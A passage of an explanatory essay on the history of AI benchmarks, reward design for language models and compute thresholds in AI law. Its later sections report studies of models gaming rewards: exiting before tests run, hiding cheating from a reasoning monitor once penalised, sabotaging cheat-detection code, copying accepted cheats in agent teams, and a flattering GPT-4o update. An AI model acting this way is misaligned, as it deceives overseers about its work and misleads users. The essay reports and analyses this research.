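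In other areas of AI, DARPA hardly measured anything. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on archives and 45 interviews, describes yearly grants of two to three million dollars to leading researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT, with few conditions. Programme managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to judge the work. At meetings they watched whether the speaker was nervous and how the other grantees reacted, although the grantees kept a "code of silence" about one another's failures. Senior researchers interviewed in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered "patient money" and a time when "everybody knew each other".

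Porter found similar personal trust among high-energy physicists. In AI, however, this trust depended on sponsors who could not check the results, and they lost it during the 1980s. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules, and found that these systems failed outside narrow tasks.

### The common task method

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed that research groups compete on recordings they had not heard, according to Koch and Peterson. Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme at the agency in 1986, ran the first such test in March 1987. He usually gets the credit for the approach, which became known as the common task method.

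The groups at BBN and Carnegie Mellon both had to transcribe spoken sentences about naval ships, drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Neither could look better by picking an easier problem, as groups could in the 1970s.

The groups also shared the same recordings, made by Texas Instruments. About half were for developing the systems and half for testing them, because a system can do perfectly on sentences used in its development and badly on new ones. In *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, Pallett (1987) told the groups to report results for all 100 test sentences and not to tune their systems by running those sentences repeatedly. He let them reuse the sentences to compare algorithms, but admitted that doing so extensively "constitutes training on test material". Visitors also read sentences aloud at each laboratory, which made it harder to stage an impressive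 demonstration. The systems were so slow that they recognised only three to five of these sentences in the half hour allowed.

Everyone reported results by the same rules. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right and added none, and groups could not leave out sentences that their systems failed to process. The rules for single words were looser. Groups had to report the share of spoken words that their system recognised, but did not have to report how many extra words it added. Suppose someone speaks ten words, and the system gets eight right, mishears one, misses one and adds three that nobody said. It has recognised 80% of the words. The usual measure today is the word error rate,

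(*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*,

where *N* is the number of words spoken, *S* the number misheard, *D* the number missed and *I* the number added. Here it is (1 + 1 + 3)/10, or 50%. Under the 1987 rule, a group could have raised its share of recognised words by making its system guess more, even if the transcript got worse.

Finally, the National Bureau of Standards (later NIST), a government laboratory that was not competing for the grants, administered the tests. Its control was incomplete at first, because in March 1987 the groups ran the tests on their own premises and could use their own scoring software. The bureau soon wrote standard software for everyone, and by early 1989 it had provided material for four rounds of tests, as Pallett reported.

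According to Koch and Peterson, BBN narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon's rule-based system in the first contest. BBN used a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely sounds and words are to follow one another, then looks for the most probable sentence. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won decisively.

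Wayne could now show sceptics that the money was producing progress, which is close to the self-defence Porter described. But the researchers lost more discretion than he did. DARPA still chose the problems, while the researchers had to work on them and submit to frequent tests, which many said made them feel back in kindergarten. In that respect, the method also fits Scott's account of central control.

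### Distrust or faster research?

The timing supports the distrust explanation, because Pierce's attacks and the collapse in funding came before the rules. People close to the programme remember it the same way. Church (2017) wrote in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, that "no other sort of program could have been funded at the time". A talk at the AAAS (2011) said the method began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud". These recollections date from decades later and come mostly from admirers of the programme, but they agree that fear of exaggeration came first and that the scientific benefits were partly a surprise.

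Other researchers had adopted similar methods without pressure from a sceptical sponsor. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM was already comparing algorithms on fixed data, with automatic scoring, before DARPA's programme began. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) quotes Pat Langley's recollection that researchers quickly adopted the collection because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones.

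Automatic scoring also made research faster. Church recalls that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began to test themselves every hour. They could make a small change and keep it if the score rose. Newcomers could enter the field without first recording hours of speech. As the field grew, researchers could no longer keep track of progress through people they knew. DARPA started a new machine translation programme in the early 1990s, and Doddington (1992) attributed its emphasis on evaluation partly to the apparent success of the speech programme.

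Distrust therefore explains DARPA's 1987 programme better than it explains the later use of its method. Wayne needed results that a sceptic would believe, whereas a group that only wanted faster research could have scored itself in private, as Jelinek's did. Researchers later had good reasons to use the method on problems that no sponsor was watching. Distrust and the desire for faster research also overlap as explanations, because steadily improving scores helped managers like Wayne defend their budgets for years before speech recognition was good enough to sell.

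### ImageNet and a narrower field

ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by about 49,000 online workers from 167 countries, became the most influential benchmark of the 2010s. In a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. Its design closely resembled a network from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000, and its designers trained it on graphics cards made for video games.

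Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks made AI research unusually productive and unusually narrow. Researchers no longer had to agree on what intelligence was before they could tell whether they were making progress. But when journals and conferences mainly reward record scores, the safest way to get published is to slightly improve the current best method. After 2012 that meant making neural networks larger, which favoured companies with a lot of data and computing power. Researchers had less reason to value methods that people could understand, or that learned from few examples. For instance, papers once plotted accuracy against the amount of training data, but tables of accuracy alone largely replaced these plots.

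In 2017 some prominent researchers criticised their own field. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht (who later analysed Meehl's case for formulas) compared it to alchemy because nobody understood why its methods worked. Church (2017) wrote in another column that the literature was "turning into a giant leaderboard" with less and less insight. Yann LeCun, who had designed the 1989 network, replied to Rahimi and Recht that rejecting working methods for lack of a theory is like looking for lost keys only under the street light. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, both sides had a point if accuracy and explanation compete for the same researchers' time.

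The evidence that the field narrowed comes from 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. The number of papers on neural networks increased enormously after 2012, while the number on other methods stayed roughly flat, so the other methods' share fell. This does not show that benchmarks caused the change. Several families of methods had coexisted for 25 years under benchmarking, and neural networks pulled ahead only when graphics cards and huge datasets became available. Koch and Peterson accept that hardware and corporate money mattered too.

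Benchmarks also twice helped an unfashionable method win. Hidden Markov models beat the rule-based systems that experts preferred, and AlexNet won after neural networks had been out of favour for years. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, suggest that shared benchmarks helped neural networks because researchers previously had no way to check whether they were a good idea. Benchmarks do seem to make researchers cautious about methods that need years of work before they can compete. But a field that has rightly concentrated on its best idea looks much like one that has abandoned a better idea too early, and researchers cannot distinguish the two by counting publications.

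### Why rankings can hold when scores do not

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". They worked even though AI researchers ignored the normal statistical practice of locking a test set away and using it once. Researchers put their test sets on the internet and tested against them thousands of times, which should have produced models that did well only on those particular examples.

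Recht and three colleagues tested this in 2019 by repeating the steps ImageNet's creators had used to collect their pictures. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures than on the old ones, so anyone relying on the published scores would have badly underestimated how often the models made mistakes. But the models' ranking barely changed, and a gain in accuracy on the old pictures generally came with at least as large a gain on the new ones.

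Hardt also describes a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. The main ImageNet-era designs, when trained on it from scratch, ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. A researcher choosing which of two designs to build on needs only the ranking. This helps explain how a field could make progress while reporting scores that did not hold elsewhere.

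Rankings are less reliable when scores are close. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that research should centre on ideas instead of scores, cites work showing that the winner often depends on which test set the researchers chose, and that chance variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gain. Hardt's evidence mostly concerns well-known designs that differed substantially. A half-point lead may therefore not show that one model is better, even if a ten-point lead holds on almost every test set.

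### Leaderboards for language models

Rankings are also less stable for language models than they were for ImageNet. The ImageNet models trained on the same pictures, but each language model learns from its developer's collection of text, which may include the test questions or many similar ones. Hardt compares this to ranking students who have prepared for an exam by different amounts. One remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before the test.

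In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested whether AI models had memorised a popular set of school arithmetic problems by writing about a thousand new questions to match it. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The most capable models did about as well on both.

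When a benchmark averages models' ranks across tasks, adding new models can also reverse the order of two existing ones, even if their own results stay the same. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third. A's average rank is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or 1.33, and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Now add two weaker models that finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, while B's average stays at 1.67, so B now leads.

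The questions may also be faulty. For several years, the scores that companies most liked to announce were on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on college-level subjects. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of its questions contained errors, so small differences between models near the top could reflect mistakes in the answer key. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure broad qualities such as reasoning or safety but did not define them clearly.

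Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, lets visitors write their own prompts instead of using a fixed set of questions. Visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the site had let a few large companies test many models privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

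Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if the versions tested are equally good. If each rating has a typical random error of 10 points, the higher of two ratings will be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 20 points too high. In 2015, ImageNet's organisers barred the Chinese company Baidu for a similar reason, after its researchers used extra accounts to test their system about 200 times in six months, when the rules allowed two tests a week. Netflix guarded against this in its contest for predicting film ratings, which ended in 2009, by using half of its secret ratings for the public leaderboard and the other half to choose the winner.

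The Arena's operators replied that it was not unfair for one developer to submit more models than another. New votes after a model's release should also remove some of the random error, and a company that tests several versions may simply find a better one. This defence does not apply to Llama 4. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its Maverick model ranked second on the leaderboard, but the version Meta had entered was specially tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when the site tested it.

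### How quickly a yardstick wears out

ImageNet remained a useful test for most of a decade, but the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, lasted little more than a year. The tier launched in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems that could take specialists weeks, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier and solved the tier's last problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI also reported that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

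A test like this separates models poorly at either end of its scale. At 5% on 50 problems, a model's score depends on two or three answers. Near the top, models that can solve 97% and 99% of such problems would fail an average of 1.5 and 0.5 problems, a difference that luck could easily hide. The test separates models best between these extremes, and the best score crossed that range in about fourteen months. A test that no longer separates the best models has not necessarily failed, because high scores may accurately reflect improvement. But researchers then need a harder test, and writing one requires increasingly expert people.

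The experts also need someone to pay them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, but Epoch did not disclose either fact until December 2024, after many mathematicians had contributed. Epoch sensibly kept some problems from OpenAI to check for an unfair advantage, a precaution DARPA's sponsors had not needed against their own scorer.

### Guiding research and certifying a product

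A benchmark can show which of two speech recognisers makes fewer errors without showing how many errors either will make in use. If the error rates are 5% and 8% on the benchmark but 20% and 30% with a hospital's own doctors and patients, a researcher could use the benchmark to choose the better recogniser, but a hospital that used it to predict errors in its medical notes would expect too few.

TIMIT, an early speech recognition dataset from DARPA's programme, contained 630 speakers, of whom 70% were men and 92% were white. Barocas and colleagues note that its creators left people with foreign accents off the published disc. Researchers could still use it to compare methods, but not to measure how well a system would serve the whole public. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial systems from five large technology companies and found an average word error rate of 35% for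 Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

Companies often present research scores as if they were product certifications. Hardt notes that chief executives have recited MMLU results to shareholders. Shareholders are in much the same position as DARPA's sceptics were, but they usually have no outside scorer. Koch and Peterson report that companies and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks AI researchers use, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a closed cycle in which the people who build AI systems also decide how to evaluate them. Rival researchers can often cope with this because they have the skill and motive to find flaws in each other's results. A hospital lacks the staff and time to do this, so it needs a test that resembles its own work and an examiner who gains nothing from a high score.

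## What language models are rewarded for

Developers use benchmarks to compare trained models and rewards to train them. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so a scoring mistake that would barely affect a benchmark ranking can make the finished model regularly give the kind of answer that was scored too highly.

Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, divides training into two stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In the first, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and software gives each attempt a reward and adjusts the model to make attempts like the best ones more likely. Kaplan credits this second stage with teaching models to write code, solve science problems and behave as helpful, honest assistants. The reward can come from a model of what people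 like, a program that checks answers, or a judge that compares answers with a written document.

Training requires a numerical reward, so using one is not evidence of distrust. Better evidence comes from cases where a developer had more than one workable option and explained its choice.

### Learning a reward from people's ratings

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people, about 900 times, which of two short video clips looked better. OpenAI applied the method to language models. For its 2022 InstructGPT models, it hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, then trained a separate model, called a reward model, to predict their rankings.

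A reward model gives each answer a score. If answer A scores *s* points more than answer B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ).

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the reward model predicts about a 73% chance that a rater will prefer it. For a 2-point lead, the chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score millions of answers without a person reading them.

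The reward score measures what a small group of contractors preferred after a few minutes' reading. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The score leaves out anything they could not judge on the spot, such as whether a confident claim about a drug was true or whether advice would work out a month later. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that both people and reward models sometimes preferred well-written answers that agreed with a user's mistake over correct ones.

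By Porter's standards, a reward model produces an unusual kind of number. The score is the same whoever runs the model, but nobody can write down the rule behind it, so critics can't check how it was reached. Researchers adopted reward models because they had no formula for what they wanted, which is almost the reverse of an institution adopting a formula because nobody trusts its judgement.

### The overoptimisation curve

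A reward model is only a proxy for what people like, and training optimizes heavily for its scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far this optimization could go before the scores stopped being a reliable guide to quality. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then searched for answers that the smaller models would score highly.

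The simplest way to search is to write *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. As *n* grows, the chosen answers move further from what the starting model would normally write. Gao and colleagues call this distance *d* and calculate it from

*d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With one answer *d* is 0, with 1,000 it is about 2.4, and with 60,000, the most they tried, it is about 3.2. The improvement in true quality followed the curve *d*(*a* − *bd*), where *a* reflects the early gains and *b* the damage from pushing too hard. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, the curve looks like this:

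| Distance *d* | Improvement in true quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

Quality peaks at a distance of 5. At a distance of 10, the answers are no better than the starting model's, although the proxy score has kept rising. The values of *a* and *b* are round numbers chosen for illustration. With these values, this kind of search would need about 200 billion answers to reach the peak, but in the experiment, quality began to decline well before 60,000 answers with the weaker reward models.

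Luck explains some of the shortfall. Suppose a score is true quality plus a random error, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points better than average, because error accounts for the other 2. But this kind of luck can only shrink the gain, so it doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Their search may have reached kinds of answers that the small reward models consistently overrated.

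Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*), on which the improvement disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice on the other curve. Larger reward models and more ratings gave better results. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point did not raise the peak, and had much the same effect as stopping early.

Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that training several reward models and using the lowest score practically eliminated the decline when picking the best of many answers, and that similar methods reduced it in reinforcement learning. Getting rid of the reward model does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that adjust a model directly from people's comparisons, and quality still followed Gao and colleagues'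 curve for reinforcement learning. Correcting for the length of answers did not help and may have made things worse. GPT-4 judged the quality in that study, so the true goal was again a stand-in.

Developers still have difficulty calculating how many ratings to buy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of ratings but found no explicit law for its effect.

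### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and fuelled users' anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

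Two useful rewards can combine badly. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The order changes when the weight passes one third, even though the individual scores stay the same. The ratings are informative, because people often press thumbs-down when an answer is wrong. But they come only from users who bother to press a button, and they record how those users felt at that moment.

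Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But the model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of these results and later called this the wrong decision. None of its tests before release measured flattery, even though its published guidelines for models already discouraged it.

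OpenAI could have delayed the update on its testers' word, so it had a real choice between judgement and measurement. It does not seem to have followed the numbers to satisfy an outside critic, but numbers can also settle arguments among colleagues. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) applies Porter's ideas to a large American e-commerce company, where one of the two researchers worked as a data scientist for six months. Staff there decided whether to trust a model partly by calculating and partly by negotiating with colleagues who had different expertise. A tester who says only that something feels off is in a weak position in such a negotiation. OpenAI later promised to block releases based on such reports even when user trials look good, which restored some of the testers' discretion.

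### Answers that a program can check

Answers to a mathematics problem can be graded without a human rater if the correct answer is known. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company trained a model called R1-Zero on such problems and on coding problems. The model earned a reward when a program found that its final answer matched the correct one or that its code passed a set of tests. It also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

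For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The software then compared each answer's reward, *r*, with those of the other answers to the same question, using

(*r* − *m*)/*s*,

where *m* is the average reward and *s* the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Say that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the first kind more likely and the second kind less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

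R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, which the program did not penalise, and the model was weaker at writing and open-ended questions. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This slightly reduced the model's performance, which DeepSeek accepted because people prefer text they can read. Measuring the neglected task and rewarding it too is a remedy consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis.

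DeepSeek chose not to use a reward model for mathematics and code because it distrusted such a grader, saying that models in large-scale training learn to exploit reward models. It also wanted to save money on the computing power needed to retrain the reward model, and to avoid complicating the process. The company had already avoided training R1-Zero on examples of human reasoning, because these are hard to collect in large numbers, carry human biases and could limit the model to human methods. DeepSeek did not mention critics, customers or regulators in explaining either choice.

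DeepSeek went back to judgement for answers that no program could check. It trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, using its earlier model V3 instead of human raters to compare them. To make V3's choices more reliable, DeepSeek had it judge each pair four times, shuffled the order of the answers and kept only the clear preferences. R1's final round of reinforcement learning still used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated), a survey of such methods, adds that this stage was feasible only once the earlier ones had made the model's reasoning solid.

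### When the model cheats the check

A program that checks answers can be wrong too. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for passing a coding task's tests and 0 for failing. The task is so hard that honest attempts pass only 20% of the time, but a trick, such as making the program quit before the tests run, always passes. If the model happens to try the trick during training, the trick will become more common, because it earns 1 while honest attempts earn an average of 0.2. If honest attempts always passed, the trick would gain nothing. The incentive to cheat is therefore strongest on the hardest tasks, just as Chicago's teachers altered more answer sheets in weak classes than in strong ones.

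Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a model had learned such tricks during training. A second model could catch much of the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning. The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the second model found signs of cheating. The first model kept cheating but often left no trace of it in its reasoning. The reasoning had been good evidence while no reward depended on it, like the census in Campbell's comparison with the Chicago vote count.

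Learning to cheat in training may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks with checks they knew it could exploit. The model learned to cheat, and in 12% of trials it also tried to sabotage code meant to help researchers detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the checks was acceptable, it still exploited them, but other misbehaviour, such as sabotage, fell by 75–90%. The experiment made cheating easier to learn than it normally is, so these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary training has the same effect.

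A developer that knows about the problem may still miss some flaws. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's December 2026 article, Anthropic has thousands of training environments (sets of tasks with their own scoring) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If only 1% of the environments had an exploitable check, a model would still encounter dozens of them.

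Models also cheat on faulty checks after training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models (some details appear in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4*, 2026). Agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had to write programs that passed a set of tests, one of which was defective. They had instructions not to get around the defective test and could report it instead. When Vaid told the agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work.

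Agents cheated much more often when they saw cheating succeed. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly, since 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned one down.

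Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the 94% does not measure how often cheating happens in real companies. The models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, identified the defective test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, got a similar result by planting an approved cheat in a software project and running Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the cheat, but it never removed it. Mawer concluded that the danger comes less from the code agents find than from the rules for accepting their work.

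### Judging answers against a written document

No program can check whether an answer was tactful, and raters may disagree about what tact requires. Developers therefore write down how a model should behave and have another model grade answers against the text. In 2022, Anthropic introduced a version of this in which a model compared two answers using a principle picked at random from a short list. Anthropic then trained a reward model on the model's choices, as developers had previously done with people's choices. In 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described a related method in which a judge model is given the company's safety rules and uses them to score answers.

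The score measures how well an answer fits the text as the judge interprets it. It doesn't account for situations that the text's writers did not foresee, or for differences between their interpretation and the judge's. The score depends on someone's discretion, even though it may look as exact as one from a mathematics checker. A merchant's accounts likewise depend on his own estimate of what his stock is worth, however strict the bookkeeping that follows.

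Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, discusses when to use rules and when to rely on judgement. It grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and manipulation harder, and do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, but says that they fail in cases nobody anticipated. Anthropic also worries that if a rigid rule makes a model recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this does the person no good, the model may learn to put protecting itself first in other situations too. The constitution therefore relies mostly on judgement and has only a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone build weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

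These arguments resemble Porter's comparison of the tax code with his accountant-kings, but here it is the model that is distrusted. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, even if its own ethical reasoning seems to favor doing so. The company explains that training is imperfect and may have given a model bad values without anyone noticing, including the model. A model with good values and one with bad values could give the same answers in every test, just as a prudent insurance manager and a reckless one could give Parliament the same assurances in 1853. Anthropic accepts that a trustworthy model will sometimes lose out under this rule, because the company cannot yet tell whether a model is trustworthy.

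OpenAI's Model Spec, a set of guidelines first published in 2024, divides discretion differently, ranking instructions by their source. Some rules bind everyone, while others are defaults that a business using the model or an ordinary user may change. A user can ask for harsher criticism of an essay, for example, but cannot unlock instructions for making a nerve agent. Much of the document specifies who can decide what, but the model still has to use judgement in applying it.

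Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, puts more weight on control. The 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

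That last demand is hard to turn into a reward. Suppose a model earns 1 for success and also earns 1 for cheating, unless a detector catches it, in which case it loses 1. If the detector catches 10% of cheats, cheating earns 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, on average. An honest report of failure must therefore earn more than 0.8 to be better than cheating. But if giving up earns 0.8 and success earns 1, the model has little to gain by attempting a difficult task. Raising the penalty to 9 would reduce the average reward for cheating to zero, but it would also punish honest work that the detector flagged by mistake. With a detector that caught half of all cheats, the original penalty of 1 would be enough. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how it would handle this problem.

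### Distrust of the company

Many people distrust AI companies, and the companies publish documents describing how their models should behave partly in response. OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that publishing these documents lets people tell intended behaviour from mistakes. For example, a ChatGPT user who dislikes a flattering reply can point to the passage in OpenAI's document that discourages flattery. Microsoft AI also consulted the public on its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*.

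The user cannot see how a judge model scored such replies, or how much that score counted relative to other rewards. With GPT-4o, the reward conflicted with the document, and people outside OpenAI discovered this only from the model's behaviour. Porter's embattled officials invited critics to check a calculation, whereas AI developers mostly publish their principles but not the calculation. This gives outsiders even less information than the British insurance law of 1870 did.

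Leading developers reward answers that a program can check because doing so makes models better at mathematics and code. Anyone with the problems and the answer key could repeat the scoring, but developers keep most of their training problems private, which suggests that they do not choose these rewards mainly to reassure outsiders. Companies have mostly justified their rewards by citing cost, unreliable graders and models that might misbehave.

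Stated reasons may be incomplete, however. For *The Objective Function*, the anthropologist Moss (2021) spent nearly two years among machine learning researchers. Moss argues that they use an objective function, the quantity that training is meant to improve, both to get their work done and to present it as authoritative. At a New York laboratory, a senior researcher told a meeting that "your objective function is subjective". DeepSeek's engineers were writing for other engineers, who would expect technical reasons, so their silence about public trust is only modest evidence that it played no part.

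## Compute and prediction-loss limits on AI development

Training requires a reward or some other number to improve, but limits on it are optional. A developer worried about its next model could promise to hold back until the model was safe, but rivals would doubt the promise because a company that broke it could pull ahead of them, and regulators would struggle to check it. Lawmakers have instead written amounts of computation into law, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text.

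### Training compute in law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For the stage in which a model learns to predict text, a good estimate is

6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from, often a word or part of one. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

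The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and guard it against theft. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The training compute for Llama 3.1 was between the two thresholds.

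Neither threshold is based on a finding that models become dangerous at that level of computation. When EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, the European Commission expected the threshold to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules for such models, partly to protect young European companies, and a high threshold exempted most of them. The American number comes from an October 2023 order by President Joe Biden, which required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No known model had used that much computation, so the order would apply only to the next generation. Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California had already used the number in a 2024 bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, partly on the grounds that smaller models could be just as dangerous,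 and a year later signed SB 53, which has the same number but lighter requirements.

Compute still had advantages for lawmakers who did not want to rely on a company's opinion of its model. A developer plans the computation before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. An inspector can check the bills for chips and electricity. Universities and small companies cannot afford enough compute to exceed the threshold. The threshold also determines only which models get extra scrutiny, not whether a company may build them. Officials in Europe kept some discretion, because the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold and a developer can argue that a model above it is harmless.

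A fixed compute threshold allows stronger models as training methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, about 27 months after training a model with 10²⁶ operations, developers could match its performance with 10²⁵. Training compute also excludes the computation a finished model uses to answer a question, which can greatly improve its answers.

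On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some of them far fewer. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, adds that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish's figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the earlier stage of training. California's law also counts both, so his figure can be compared with its threshold. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same discussion that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be exceptions that used more than 10²⁶ operations.

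A company that has trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations remains subject to SB 53, but it must report only incidents that involve such a model. McCandlish said that this threshold had already left an incident connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently. That makes the request more believable, though Anthropic cannot know its competitors' figures. Training compute can be calculated with simple multiplication, but few people know the inputs because developers usually keep them secret.

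### What prediction loss measures

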